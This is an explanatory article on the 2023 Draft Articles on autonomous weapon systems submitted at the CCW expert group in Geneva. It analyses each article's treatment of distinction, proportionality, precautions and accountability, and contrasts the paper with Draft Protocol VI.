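# The 2023 US-led Draft Articles on Autonomous Weapon Systems at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

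## The forum, the law and the origin of the paper

The *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) are a diplomatic paper of seven articles that Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted to a UN expert group in Geneva in March 2023. They deal with weapons that, once activated, can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further action by an operator. The sponsors held that existing law forbids some of these weapons and that states can use the others lawfully if they take certain measures. They did not propose a treaty, although most states in the debate wanted one. A group led by Latin American countries had already drafted one in 2022, called Draft Protocol VI.

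### A convention with optional protocols

The expert group belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that states negotiated in 1980 to restrict weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Almost all of its rules about weapons are in separate protocols, of which there were five when the group took up autonomous weapons. These covered fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state that joins the convention must accept at least two protocols. A protocol binds only the states that have accepted it, and a sixth would enter into force once twenty states had accepted it.

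The CCW's members decide by consensus, so no text passes while any of them formally objects. One state can therefore stop all the others from making a protocol on autonomous weapons within the CCW, even though it could easily stay out of that protocol itself. The expert group works under the same rule. The chair's draft of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) reproduces the group's mandate, which was to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus".

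The two years before the draft articles showed what this means in practice. Boulanin recounts in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, that many delegations hoped for a new political commitment at the CCW's review conference in December 2021. Russia and a few others, notably India and Cuba, opposed most of the group's draft report, so the Belgian chair could issue it only as a personal summary. In March 2022, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, delegations spent two days of a five-day session arguing over whether and how to meet at all, until the new chair made the session informal. In July the group adopted a report after cutting most of its substance. The report kept a recommendation to "intensify" work on the proposals the following year.

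Critics of the forum see episodes like these as part of a pattern. *Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* blames a small group of highly militarised states for using consensus to dilute reports and hold up new rules, and Acheson (2023), in *Taking on the War-Builders*, calls the CCW "veto-based". Consensus also has an advantage, because a text that passes has the support of the major military powers, whose autonomous weapons matter most. The treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions came from separate conferences where no state had a veto, and the United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither.

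### The rules of war that the paper restates

International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law on how parties may fight an armed conflict, whichever of them started it. The draft articles rest on a handful of its rules, which the sponsors defined in an annex. Three of them govern each individual attack:

- Distinction. Attackers may aim only at combatants and other military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A drone crew may strike a tank but not the bakery beside it.
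- Proportionality. The civilian harm that an attacker expects must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Bringing down a full apartment block to kill one lookout would break this rule.
- Precautions in attack. Those who plan and carry out an attack must take feasible steps to spare civilians, "feasible" meaning practicable in the circumstances of the time, military considerations included. An example is holding back a strike on an arms depot until the civilian workers next door have gone home.

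Commanders must judge proportionality before an attack, based on what they expect to happen, so the number of civilians actually killed does not determine whether the attack was lawful. This is difficult with an autonomous weapon, because the commander has to make the judgment before knowing exactly what the weapon will strike, or when.

The remaining rule concerns the weapon itself, regardless of how carefully it is used. IHL forbids weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, such as a long-range rocket that can't be aimed at anything smaller than a city. It also forbids weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, such as a shell designed to wound with plastic fragments that don't show up on X-rays. The sponsors added a catch-all from the group's earlier conclusions, which covers any weapon that is "otherwise incapable of being used in accordance with" IHL.

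These principles were not new in 2023, and many of them appear in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States signed but never ratified. The preamble of the draft articles traces them to established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. It also recalls the International Court of Justice's view that such principles apply to past, present and future weapons.

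### The expert group and its 2023 session

Autonomous weapons reached the CCW's agenda in 2013. Informal meetings of experts followed from 2014, and in 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records, the convention's fifth review conference established the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to all member states and first met in 2017. Its main achievement before the draft articles was a list of eleven Guiding Principles, which the CCW's members endorsed in 2019. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible for decisions on their use because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", and states must determine whether a new weapon would be lawful when they develop or acquire it. The principles also name the CCW as an appropriate framework for dealing with autonomous weapons. They give little detail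 on human control, providing only that interaction between human and machine "may take various forms" and should ensure compliance with the law. They contain no definition of an autonomous weapon, no specific ban, and no choice between a treaty and a non-binding instrument, which is probably why every member could accept them.

For 2023 the members gave the GGE ten days, from 6 to 10 March and from 15 to 19 May, under Ambassador Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil. The group was to "intensify the consideration of proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account the existing CCW protocols as one example. This mandate allowed for a treaty but did not require one. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that it was essentially the previous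 mandate with "intensify" added.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists six working papers for that year. Austria proposed prohibiting systems that humans cannot sufficiently control, and left open the possibility of a ban on systems that target people. The State of Palestine proposed detailed legal rules, including a ban on targeting humans directly. Pakistan called for a legal instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. Russia described its armed forces' approach to weapons with artificial intelligence, and wanted each state to set its own standards of control. The US-led group submitted the draft articles. Fourteen states, most of them sponsors of Draft Protocol VI, argued for binding rules in a paper that was not yet on the chair's document list in early May.

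The deepest division among these papers already existed in 2022. Boulanin observes that some of that year's proposals started from the premise that IHL is sufficient and offered voluntary measures to help states comply, while others held that IHL is insufficient and that autonomous weapons need new limits. The US-led group and Russia both considered IHL sufficient but agreed on little else. In 2022 the US-led group was willing to discuss a list of prohibited weapons, while Russia resisted most of the chair's text.

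### From good practices to articles

The draft articles developed from an earlier paper by the same six states, *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies*. The United States had recommended a non-binding code of conduct in 2021. The six states presented the paper in March 2022, and the UN issued it as an official document that August.

The 2022 paper already had a part headed "Weapons Prohibited from Use in All Circumstances", although the titles suggest that a list of good practices turned into a set of prohibitions. It named three things that states must not design: weapons for attacking the civilian population, weapons whose incidental harm to civilians would invariably be excessive, and autonomous functions for attacks that would not be the responsibility of a human command. All three reappear in Article 1 of the draft articles with modest changes, the clearest being that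 the ban on targeting civilians now extends to civilian objects.

One of the larger changes was the addition of a definition, which the six states had not included in 2022. Their text that year referred to "weapons systems based on emerging technologies" and added that it might be of particular relevance where the operator does not pick out a specific target before activation. In 2023 they defined an autonomous weapon system by its ability to "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" after someone has activated it, with no more input from an operator. According to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, this is the definition in the Pentagon's revised directive, issued that January.

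The rules on use also became much more detailed. The 2022 paper gave distinction, proportionality and precautions a short paragraph each, which did little more than restate the general rule with a reference to autonomous weapons. The 2023 paper moved the general rules to an annex and gave each principle its own article on what commanders, operators and planners must do. The new material included conditions for relying on an autonomous function, a requirement that the weapon perform with "adequate reliability", and a list of information for commanders to weigh when they estimate civilian harm.

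Article 4 rewords the 2022 sentence on proportionality in a way that could make a legal difference. The 2022 sentence stated an impersonal rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive. Article 4 instead forbids a commander to use the weapon when "the commander has assessed" that the harm will be excessive. Read alone, that sentence would not apply to a commander who never made the assessment. However, the annex keeps the impersonal rule, and the sponsors presumably meant the two to be read together.

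The 2022 paper stated that every internationally wrongful act involving such a weapon engages the responsibility of the state, and it called for independent ethics reviews where feasible, safeguards against hacking, and attention to the risk that terrorists acquire the weapons. The seven articles omit all of this, although the annexes reprint older GGE conclusions that cover part of it. A list of ways to limit a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale of operation moved to Article 1 with stronger wording. Earlier, these were measures that risk mitigation "can include", but Article 1 says developers "should" consider them so that the weapon's effects remain controllable.

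The ending changed too. Under the 2022 text, the parties would "intend to" implement the practices "as appropriate", exchange experience voluntarily and keep the text under review. The 2023 text took the form of a treaty, but its Article 7 replaced the earlier ending with a statement that the articles create no legal obligation.

The paper most likely took a new form because the debate had changed. Boulanin reports that by 2022 a consensus was emerging that a "two-tiered" approach, banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, was a useful way to organise the discussion. At an online consultation on 20 February 2023, the United States proposed dividing the group's work into characterisation, prohibitions, regulations and accountability. According to Varella's (2023) *Report on the GGE Virtual Informal Consultation*, the US delegation presented this as a way to accommodate the two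 tiers. The draft articles follow much the same plan, and their full title includes the phrase "prohibitions and other regulatory measures".

In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States argued that states should clarify how the rules of IHL apply to these weapons in particular and how to implement them effectively, and offered the draft articles as the means of doing so. On a treaty, the head of its delegation had repeatedly said in 2022 that "form should follow function", meaning that states should agree on the content before deciding on the legal form. Canada argued similarly in March 2023 that voluntary guidelines did not exclude a binding instrument later, once states had agreed on definitions. Acheson answered that certain states had deliberately drawn out the search for definitions to prevent legal rules. Canada was right that states could turn agreed guidelines into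 a treaty, but in a consensus body every member would have to want that step, and several had made clear that they did not.

Moyes and Sohrabi (2023), writing for the British organisation Article 36 in *Constructive conversations in the CCW provide a foundation for productive work elsewhere*, called the new paper a "revised version of their joint document" and found that it added little clarity about which weapons fall under the prohibition. Comparison with the 2022 text supports this, since the prohibitions barely changed. They say less about the articles on use, where the sponsors had done most of their new work.

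### Versions and sponsors

The original paper has the UN symbol CCW/GGE.1/2023/WP.4. It dates from the opening of the March session, which began on 6 March, or just before. *States make progress on policy at UN discussions*, an account by Stop Killer Robots, the campaign for a treaty, places the new working papers "at the outset of the meeting". A first revision, Rev.1, followed on 13 March, the Monday after the session closed.

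Poland joined the sponsors with the second revision (Rev.2). The chair's draft report of 6 May still lists Rev.1 and its six sponsors. Rev.2 is dated 15 May, the day the second session opened, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law. The phrases the note quotes from Rev.2, including the core of Article 7, match Rev.1 word for word.

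The sponsors resubmitted the paper in 2024 and 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists ten sponsors for the 2024 version, and UNODA lists eleven for 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* confirms that the title stayed the same throughout. All quotations from the draft articles are from Rev.1.

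| Version | Date | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| 2023/WP.4 | About 6 March 2023 | Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| 2023/WP.4/Rev.1 | 13 March 2023 | The same six |
| 2023/WP.4/Rev.2 | 15 May 2023 | Seven, with Poland |
| 2024/WP.10 | 2024, probably late August | Ten, with Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania |
| 2025/WP.7 | 2025 | Eleven, with Czechia |

All five newcomers are NATO members in central and eastern Europe. No state from Africa, Latin America or the Middle East has sponsored any of these versions. Some sponsors have also worked with states outside the group. In 2025, Australia, Canada, Estonia, Poland and the United Kingdom signed a separate working paper with Denmark, Germany, Portugal, Singapore and Sweden.

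## What the draft articles prohibit and require

Article 1 of the draft articles covers the design and development of autonomous weapon systems. Articles 2 to 5 cover the decision to attack, and Article 6 covers the training, orders and investigations related to that decision.

The following case, including its numbers, is invented to show which questions the articles' wording settles and which it leaves to the commander's judgement. A commander defending a bridge expects six enemy armoured vehicles to come down a valley within the hour. The commander has one loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target and then dives on it. It will search 12 square kilometres for up to 40 minutes, attack the first vehicle it classifies as armoured, and disarm itself if it finds none. In tests it recognised 90% of armoured vehicles and misclassified 2% of civilian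 vehicles as armoured. Staff officers estimate that 30 civilian cars, lorries and tractors are in the valley, with two people in each.

### The definition

Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States define an autonomous weapon system by what it can do once activated, and the loitering munition clearly qualifies. The United States explained in its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General that the Pentagon wrote its own, similar definition to describe weapons like Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles and has been in service for decades. Neither definition depends on whether a weapon uses artificial intelligence or how sophisticated its software is. The US government compares that question to whether a rocket burns solid or liquid fuel, which makes no legal difference.

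The Pentagon's version has only the words "select and engage targets". The six states added "identify", which probably changes little, and "with lethal force", which drew criticism. In *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry in April 2023, Minor objected that death is a possible outcome of using any weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon. SIPRI makes the same point and adds that autonomous weapons can injure people or destroy property without killing anyone. Stop Killer Robots reported from the March session that Norway and the Netherlands also wanted to drop the "lethality" qualifier from the debate.

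The critics seem to be right. Phalanx, the Pentagon's own leading example, fires at missiles, which have nobody on board, so a strict reading could exclude it from the definition. The sponsors' text partly addresses this. The definition is "without prejudice" to other understandings of the term, and an annex repeats a 2018 conclusion that the word "lethal" in the group's mandate leaves all the rules on the conduct of hostilities in force. IHL would therefore still apply to a weapon that only destroys unmanned radars, but the specific measures in the articles might not. Minor otherwise found the scope broadly right. The later characterisation in the *Rolling text* (2025), from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), has "identify, select, and engage a target" without "lethal force" after it.

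### Article 1: design and development

Article 1 repeats the IHL ban on using inherently unlawful weapons and extends it to their design. It includes the three design bans from the 2022 paper, under which states must not design an autonomous weapon to target civilians or civilian objects or spread terror, to carry out attacks that would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm, or to carry out attacks for which the commanders and operators would not be responsible.

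Moyes and Sohrabi complain that the paper adds little clarity about what is prohibited, and they are right about this list. No government would defend a weapon built to terrorise civilians. Because of the word "invariably", a weapon that caused excessive harm in nine attacks out of ten would not be covered. The ban on attacks without a responsible human may be close to empty. Acheson objected to a French proposal to ban weapons that operate wholly outside a chain of command, because people always develop and deploy weapons, so such weapons arguably cannot exist. The same objection applies here, and the US position strengthens it. The United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) says that the use of machines is no basis for excluding anyone's legal responsibility. If so, it is hard to think of an attack that would not be somebody's responsibility, except perhaps one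 by a weapon that went on choosing new missions after its orders had lapsed.

In 2024, the United States defended narrow prohibitions by arguing that autonomous weapons are not inherently unlawful, and that broader bans could hold back "smart" weapons and favour "dumb" ones that put civilians at greater risk. This argument is a reason not to ban more, but it does not show that the three bans would stop any weapon a state might want to build.

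The stronger second paragraph of Article 1 allows states to develop an autonomous weapon only if its effects are "capable of being anticipated and controlled" to the extent that distinction and proportionality require in the circumstances of its use. A weapon that kept learning after launch, so that its users could no longer predict what it would strike, would have trouble meeting that condition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), which states that weapons whose machine learning changes their behaviour during an attack would likely be indiscriminate by nature.

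Article 1 is aimed at systems that cannot be lawful "under any circumstances", whereas the ICRC holds that a weapon must be capable of lawful use in all its normal or expected circumstances. The ICRC's test would rule out a weapon that can be used lawfully only in empty desert but that a state expects to use in towns. Under Article 1, the state could argue that the weapon itself is lawful and need only be kept in the desert.

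Developers "should" support the condition with rigorous testing and a legal review. Besides the limits on targets, duration, area and scale carried over from 2022, they should consider features that reduce unintended bias in the weapon's AI and operators' tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, known as automation bias. Even Stop Killer Robots called such measures valuable. But the text requires only "consideration" of these features, so a developer could consider one, such as a self-destruct mechanism, and still leave it out.

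The word "should" is also weaker than the duty most of the sponsors already have. Five of the six original sponsors are parties to Additional Protocol I, which requires them to review new weapons. The United States is not a party, and in 2020 it described such reviews as good practice and denied that customary law requires them.

The loitering munition easily complies with Article 1. Its makers built it to find armoured vehicles, a commander launches it, the tests give a basis for predicting what it will hit, and its search area and 40-minute limit confine its effects.

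### Article 2: when a combatant may rely on the machine

A combatant who relies on a weapon's autonomous functions must do so in good faith, based on the information available at the time, and with due diligence in applying the rules on attacks. Whether this reliance is lawful may depend on factors such as the function's expected performance, the alternatives that customary military practice offers, and the urgency of the situation. The draft articles do not rank these factors.

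Most of this reasoning comes from the United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), which distinguishes three uses of autonomy. First, an operator may fire a homing missile at an air-defence system they have already found, in which case the law applies almost as it would to an ordinary missile. Second, a commander may use a machine's assessment, such as a radar's estimate of where enemy shells came from, to decide what to strike. Third, a commander may activate a weapon against targets nobody has yet seen, as with a system that shoots down incoming rockets or a field of anti-tank mines in a mountain pass. The loitering munition falls under this third use.

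The 2019 paper developed the test of reliance for a machine's assessment. The United States thought it reasonable to act on it if the system rarely mistook civilian objects for military ones, other intelligence supported the assessment, and fighting was under way. It thought an immediate strike unreasonable if errors were common, the context contradicted the assessment, and there was time to look again. The test's factors were the error rate, whether the operator gave the machine's output appropriate weight against other evidence, and urgency. Article 2 replaces the second factor with "alternatives". This makes some sense for a weapon that fires by itself, because its user relies on it at launch, before there is any output to weigh. But it also removes the clearest reminder that a person should compare the machine's output with other evidence.

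The case for the commander at the bridge relying on the munition depends largely on the available alternatives. That choice would be hard to defend if the column were still hours away and a piloted drone could check each vehicle, and much easier to defend if the column were close and there were no drone. For situations in between, the article identifies the right considerations but does not determine whether relying on the munition would be justified.

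### Article 3: distinction, and how reliable is reliable enough

Article 3 requires commanders and operators to intend to strike "specific or potential targets" that are military objectives. Without the words "or potential", the article would prohibit launching a weapon at a tank that has not yet appeared. The weapon also "needs to perform with adequate reliability" so that its force goes where the user intends.

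The commander clearly has the required intention, because armoured vehicles are military objectives by nature. Reliability is harder to judge. If the munition mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for targets and recognises 90% of armoured ones, thirty civilian vehicles produce 0.6 expected false matches and six armoured vehicles produce 5.4 correct ones. If it comes across vehicles at random and attacks the first match, the chance that it hits a civilian vehicle is 0.6 out of 6, or 10%. That chance rises to 40% if only one armoured vehicle turns up, and any strike is a mistake if none does.

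The articles do not indicate whether 10% is adequate. The 2019 US paper also set no figure for its similar phrase, "sufficient reliability", though it gave the example of a system that consistently picks out incoming projectiles. States have had trouble agreeing even on the principle. After the GGE's May 2023 session, the ICRC reported that most delegations had supported a requirement in the chair's draft for systems to be predictable, reliable and explainable, but that the final conclusions omitted it.

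The sponsors' best answer is that the text ties reliability to "the circumstances of its use". The United States argued similarly that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and context. The example partly supports this reasoning, because the same munition with the same 2% error rate is four times as likely to hit civilians when one armoured vehicle comes as when six do. A fixed limit on the error rate would therefore leave out most of what determines the risk to civilians. However, states could limit the expected share of wrong strikes, or at least require commanders to estimate it, and the articles do neither.

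The ICRC is stricter. It considers activating a weapon against a type of military vehicle to be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. A 10% chance might well meet that description. The ICRC would also confine autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and radars, a limit that Article 3 does not include. It warns that a weapon set to target utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

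Article 3 also lets a commander who wants to deny a location to the enemy treat the location itself, rather than vehicles, as a military objective and operate the weapon there. The reliability requirement is then only that force should "remain within such locations". Read literally, Article 3 would not require a munition guarding the valley floor to distinguish a tank from a tractor, provided that it stayed inside the boundary. Articles 4 and 5, and the general rule against attacking civilians, would still protect civilians there.

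### Article 4: proportionality

A commander must not use the weapon, or authorise others to, after assessing that the expected civilian harm will be excessive. For that assessment Article 4 lists six kinds of information, all of which the commander at the bridge has or could get:

- the presence of civilians in the area during the search (60 people in 30 vehicles);
- how many military targets the weapon could find there (six);
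- how well it identifies them (90%, with 2% false matches);
- the danger to civilians when it strikes a genuine target;
- how well any precautions work;
- the benefit of the attack, such as protecting friendly forces or diverting the enemy.

Suppose that a strike on a civilian vehicle kills everyone in it, and that a strike on an armoured vehicle has a one in ten chance of killing a bystander. The expected number of civilian deaths is then 0.2 from mistaken strikes and 0.09 from correct ones, or about 0.3 in all. The commander must weigh this against a 90% chance of destroying one of the six vehicles if the munition strikes at all. Article 4 helps the commander estimate these figures but does not indicate whether 0.3 deaths are excessive. This gap is not particular to the draft, since the proportionality rule has never specified how many civilian deaths a given military gain can justify.

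A more serious gap is that the articles do not specify what the commander should weigh. Article 4 refers to harm from "the use of the weapon system", which suggests adding up everything that happens between activation and shutdown. The ICRC holds that users must ensure every possible strike would be proportionate, and may combine the military advantage of several strikes only if the strikes are related, for example because they all help to disable one air-defence system. The difference is small for a single munition, but for fifty munitions over a city it could determine whether the attack counts as proportionate, because a large total advantage might mask individual strikes that achieve very little. Minor points out that existing law gives no guidance on how long an attack can last or how large an area it can cover, and the articles do not add any.

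Article 4 also uses softer wording than a 2020 US proposal, under which all available and relevant information "is to" inform the estimate of harm. Under Article 4, commanders "should" consider that information, which "may" include the six items.

### Article 5: precautions, and the weapon as a precaution

Commanders and planners "need to assess" which precautions are feasible. The article suggests changing the place or time of the operation, giving warnings, monitoring the weapon, and choosing munitions or methods that endanger civilians less while offering at least the same military advantage.

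Waiting until dark could greatly reduce the risk in the valley. If only five civilian vehicles are on the road then, the chance of a mistaken strike falls from 10% to about 2%, and expected deaths fall from 0.3 to about 0.13. But the column may arrive before dark, and only the commander can judge whether waiting is feasible. Warning drivers might also alert the enemy.

Monitoring protects people only if somebody can act on what they see. According to the ICRC, the precautions required by existing law include doing everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful. Article 5 doesn't mention this duty, and no other article requires a means of calling off the weapon, although an annex repeats an older GGE conclusion that human responsibility "could extend to intervention" where possible or feasible. The omission is surprising because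 the ability to abort would help an operator who sees the munition turn towards a tractor more than most of the measures that Article 5 lists.

The last and most distinctive provision says that commanders "may need to consider" using an autonomous weapon when that could itself be a feasible precaution. The United States argued in 2019 that a system able to pick out enemy forces entering an area could be more discriminate than a minefield or an artillery barrage, and that IHL might then even call for its use. This argument is persuasive if the commander's only other option is to shell the valley road, with 60 civilians on or near it. The ICRC stresses the opposite case, in which precautions may oblige a commander to choose a non-autonomous weapon because it allows a warning or a last-second intervention. The article allows both comparisons but states only the one that favours autonomy.

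### Article 6 and the annexes

Under Article 6, on accountability, a state should deploy autonomous weapons only within its general system for implementing IHL. That system includes training in the law, domestic law for holding personnel to account, a responsible chain of human command, and procedures for reporting and investigating possible violations and acting on the findings. The state should also provide understandable controls, guidance, training on what the weapon can and cannot do, and suitable rules of engagement.

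If the munition destroys a tractor and kills two farmers, the unit should report it and the state should investigate. Investigators could ask whether the commander knew the 2% figure, whether the training had covered mixed traffic, and whether the orders allowed the launch. They might still find that nobody broke the law. The United States maintained in 2020 that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction is not a violation of IHL "as such", and that a decision must be judged on what the decision-maker knew at the time. The same is true of a stray shell, but Minor fears that automation will reduce the human role in legal decisions until meaningful accountability becomes impossible. The United States replies that automatic logs, which Article 6 does not require, could make investigations easier.

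Three annexes follow the articles. Annex I states the general IHL rules, and Annex II reprints the eleven Guiding Principles. Annex III collects the GGE's agreed conclusions from 2017 to 2022 under six headings, from the characteristics of the weapons to ways of reducing risk. One conclusion is that "human judgement is essential" to lawful use, a phrase that is not in the articles.

### What the verbs show

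The sponsors graded the duties by their choice of verb:

| Wording | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| "must", "must not", "may only" | The three design bans and controllable effects (Article 1); good faith and due diligence (2); intent to strike military objectives (3); no use after finding the harm excessive (4) |
| "need to" | Adequate reliability (3); assessing precautions (5) |
| "should" | Testing, legal review and design limits (1); considering relevant information (4); the whole of Article 6 |
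| "may", "may need to" | The factors for reliance (2); the examples of information (4) and precautions (5); the autonomous weapon as a precaution (5) |

The draft articles generally use "must" for what the sponsors regarded as existing law and "should" for good practice. They seem to use "need to" for what a commander has to do in practice to obey a legal rule, without quite making it a separate rule. The design bans go slightly beyond restating existing law, since the IHL rule that Article 1 cites is about use.

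Article 6 lists both legal training for armed forces and a responsible chain of human command under "should". But the Geneva Conventions already oblige states to teach the law to their armed forces, and under the Guiding Principles in Annex II accountability "must be ensured", including through such a chain of command. Article 7 prevents Article 6 from weakening any existing obligation, but an officer who read only Article 6 could mistake several legal duties for recommendations.

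## Legal status and the contrast with Draft Protocol VI

Article 7 determines the legal effect of every "must" and "should" in the other six articles. In it, Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States state that their articles clarify existing IHL and specify measures for complying with it, but "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation".

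A state therefore cannot breach the draft articles themselves, only the law behind them. If a defence ministry designed a weapon to terrorise civilians but never fielded it, the design would conflict with Article 1 but might not breach the underlying IHL rule, which covers use. A commander who follows all six articles can also still act unlawfully. Under Article 7, for example, a commander who failed to call off an unlawful attack could not argue in defence that Article 5 omits that duty.

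The rest of the paper reads more like a treaty. The Draft Articles open in the name of the "High Contracting Parties", the usual term for states that have joined a treaty, and have them "affirm" prohibitions and measures "for States to implement".

### What a text without legal force could do

The draft articles could still have influenced the law if the CCW's members had adopted them. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty takes into account later agreements between its parties about its meaning, even if those agreements are not binding. This rule would have applied imperfectly, because the CCW and the main IHL treaties have different members. But military lawyers could hardly have ignored a reading of the law that the United States, Russia, China and India had all accepted.

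An agreed interpretation can also keep the law from developing. If every member had agreed to a list of precautions that omitted the power to abort an attack, a state could have cited the list as evidence that IHL does not require that power. Article 7 would be a weak rebuttal because it preserves existing obligations without defining them.

The draft articles would have had a more practical use in military manuals and weapons reviews. The United Kingdom had proposed a non-binding manual on autonomous weapons in March 2022. According to Anand and Puscas, it was to cover how IHL applies at each stage of a weapon's life, and was modelled on documents such as the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations and the San Remo Manual on naval warfare. Article 4 would fit easily into such a manual. A weapons reviewer could use the six kinds of information it lists to decide what test data to demand from a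 manufacturer, such as how often the weapon mistakes a tractor for a tank.

Finally, other governments could have publicly held a state to the text. Critics doubted that this would achieve much. In Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’*, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association warned that any state could endorse non-binding principles and then "violate them with impunity". Klare was talking about a separate US declaration on military AI, and his objection only partly applies to the draft articles. Violating an article that restates IHL, such as the ban on attacking civilians, is still illegal and may be a war crime. The objection is much stronger for measures that go beyond existing law, such as understandable controls, because a state that ignored them would face embarrassment at most.

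### Draft Protocol VI and its sponsors

The rival proposal would have created new obligations. An informal group of ten states, including Argentina, Costa Rica, Palestine and the Philippines, had already called for a CCW protocol in 2021. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that they wanted to ban both fully autonomous weapons and antipersonnel ones, which target people. In March 2022 an overlapping group, made up of Argentina and nine other states, followed with the *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which recommended a mandate to negotiate a binding text.

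*Draft Protocol VI* (2022), sponsored by Argentina and ten other states, was ready in July, and the UN issued it in August. Seven of the eleven sponsors were Latin American: Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Panama and Uruguay. The others were Kazakhstan, Nigeria, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. The draft has no separate ban on antipersonnel weapons.

In 2023 the same eleven states submitted another paper, WP.6, for which UNODA also lists Colombia, Palestine and Peru as sponsors. All quotations from Draft Protocol VI are from the 2022 text, and points about its wording may not apply to WP.6.

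The protocol would cover weapons that select, target and engage "to apply force without human intervention". This is close to the US-led definition but leaves out the word "lethal", so the protocol would clearly cover a gun that shoots down missiles.

### Meaningful human control

The term "meaningful human control" entered the CCW debate in 2013. Draft Protocol VI defines it partly as the human judgment and intervention needed to maintain "human agency, responsibility, proportionality and accountability" in decisions about using a weapon. The definition also requires that operators be able to supervise the weapon effectively, interact with it as necessary, and "deactivate, terminate, or abort" its operation.

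The threshold is nearly circular, because it requires enough control to keep humans responsible without indicating how much is enough. Minor offers a more concrete version, in which users must understand which unintended objects could trigger the weapon and must limit how long and over what area it operates. Draft Protocol VI contains neither limit. The draft articles are non-binding but more specific on this point, because they call for developers to consider both limits.

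The power to abort is a much clearer requirement, and a demanding one for some militaries. Minor notes that states want autonomous weapons partly because they can operate in contested environments. The enemy often jams radio signals in such places, and an operator who can't reach a weapon can't call it off. The draft requires states to retain meaningful human control through a weapon's whole life cycle, "including by remote or controlled deactivation", and a timer that disarms the weapon without a radio signal might count as controlled deactivation.

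Some states rejected the idea altogether. According to Acheson, Israel argued in March 2023 that IHL doesn't require any form of human control because its rules do not prescribe how states should comply with them. But the British government, one of the sponsors of the draft articles, regards weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" as unacceptable. Minor considers this standard similar in content to meaningful human control.

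### How one word narrows the ban

Draft Protocol VI would forbid states to develop, produce, possess, acquire, deploy, transfer or use certain autonomous weapons under any circumstances. The ban would cover a weapon only if both its autonomous functions are designed for attacks outside meaningful human control and its use does not comply with the principles of IHL or the dictates of public conscience. The draft gives examples of non-compliance, such as weapons that can't distinguish between civilians, enemy combatants and combatants who are out of the fight because they are wounded or have surrendered.

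Read literally, the "and" means that the ban applies only to weapons that meet both conditions. A weapon that hunts tanks in an empty desert and cannot be recalled is outside meaningful human control, but the ban does not cover it if its use complies with IHL and does not offend public conscience. It also does not cover an inherently indiscriminate weapon under close human supervision, although existing law already forbids using one. On this reading, the protocol would ban few weapons that IHL does not already rule out. It would mainly add a ban on the steps before use, such as production and transfer.

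The sponsors almost certainly meant something broader. In a press release that July, the Philippine Mission to the UN in Geneva (2022) described a ban on weapons that humans cannot control and said it "also covers" weapons that do not comply with IHL. Anand and Puscas likewise treat the two as separate prohibitions. If the draft had "or" instead of "and", the desert weapon would be illegal however accurately it struck, and the protocol would go well beyond current law.

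A state could try to reach the same result without changing the word by arguing that any attack outside meaningful human control offends public conscience. But then every weapon that met the control condition would also meet the other condition, making the other condition pointless, and lawyers usually avoid readings that have this effect.

### Duties and machinery

The protocol's further duties are broad, and some are probably too strict for any military to meet. States would have to keep their weapons free of data that could "perpetuate or amplify social biases", which is hard to guarantee for any large dataset about people. They would also have to ensure that weapon systems do not cause "lasting environmental damage", whereas Additional Protocol I prohibits environmental damage only if it is widespread, long-term and severe. The new duty is not limited to autonomous weapons, so taken literally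 it could cover ordinary shells that contaminate farmland.

The rules on review are more workable. A state would have to review a weapon for compliance with international law during development and again after any modification that changes its effects or use, including changes that result from the weapon's own learning. This closes a gap, since a weapon that learns in the field may behave differently from the version that was approved. But states would also have to be transparent about "all aspects" of development, in a clause with no exception for military secrets. The draft mentions national security only in a neighbouring clause on interdisciplinary research.

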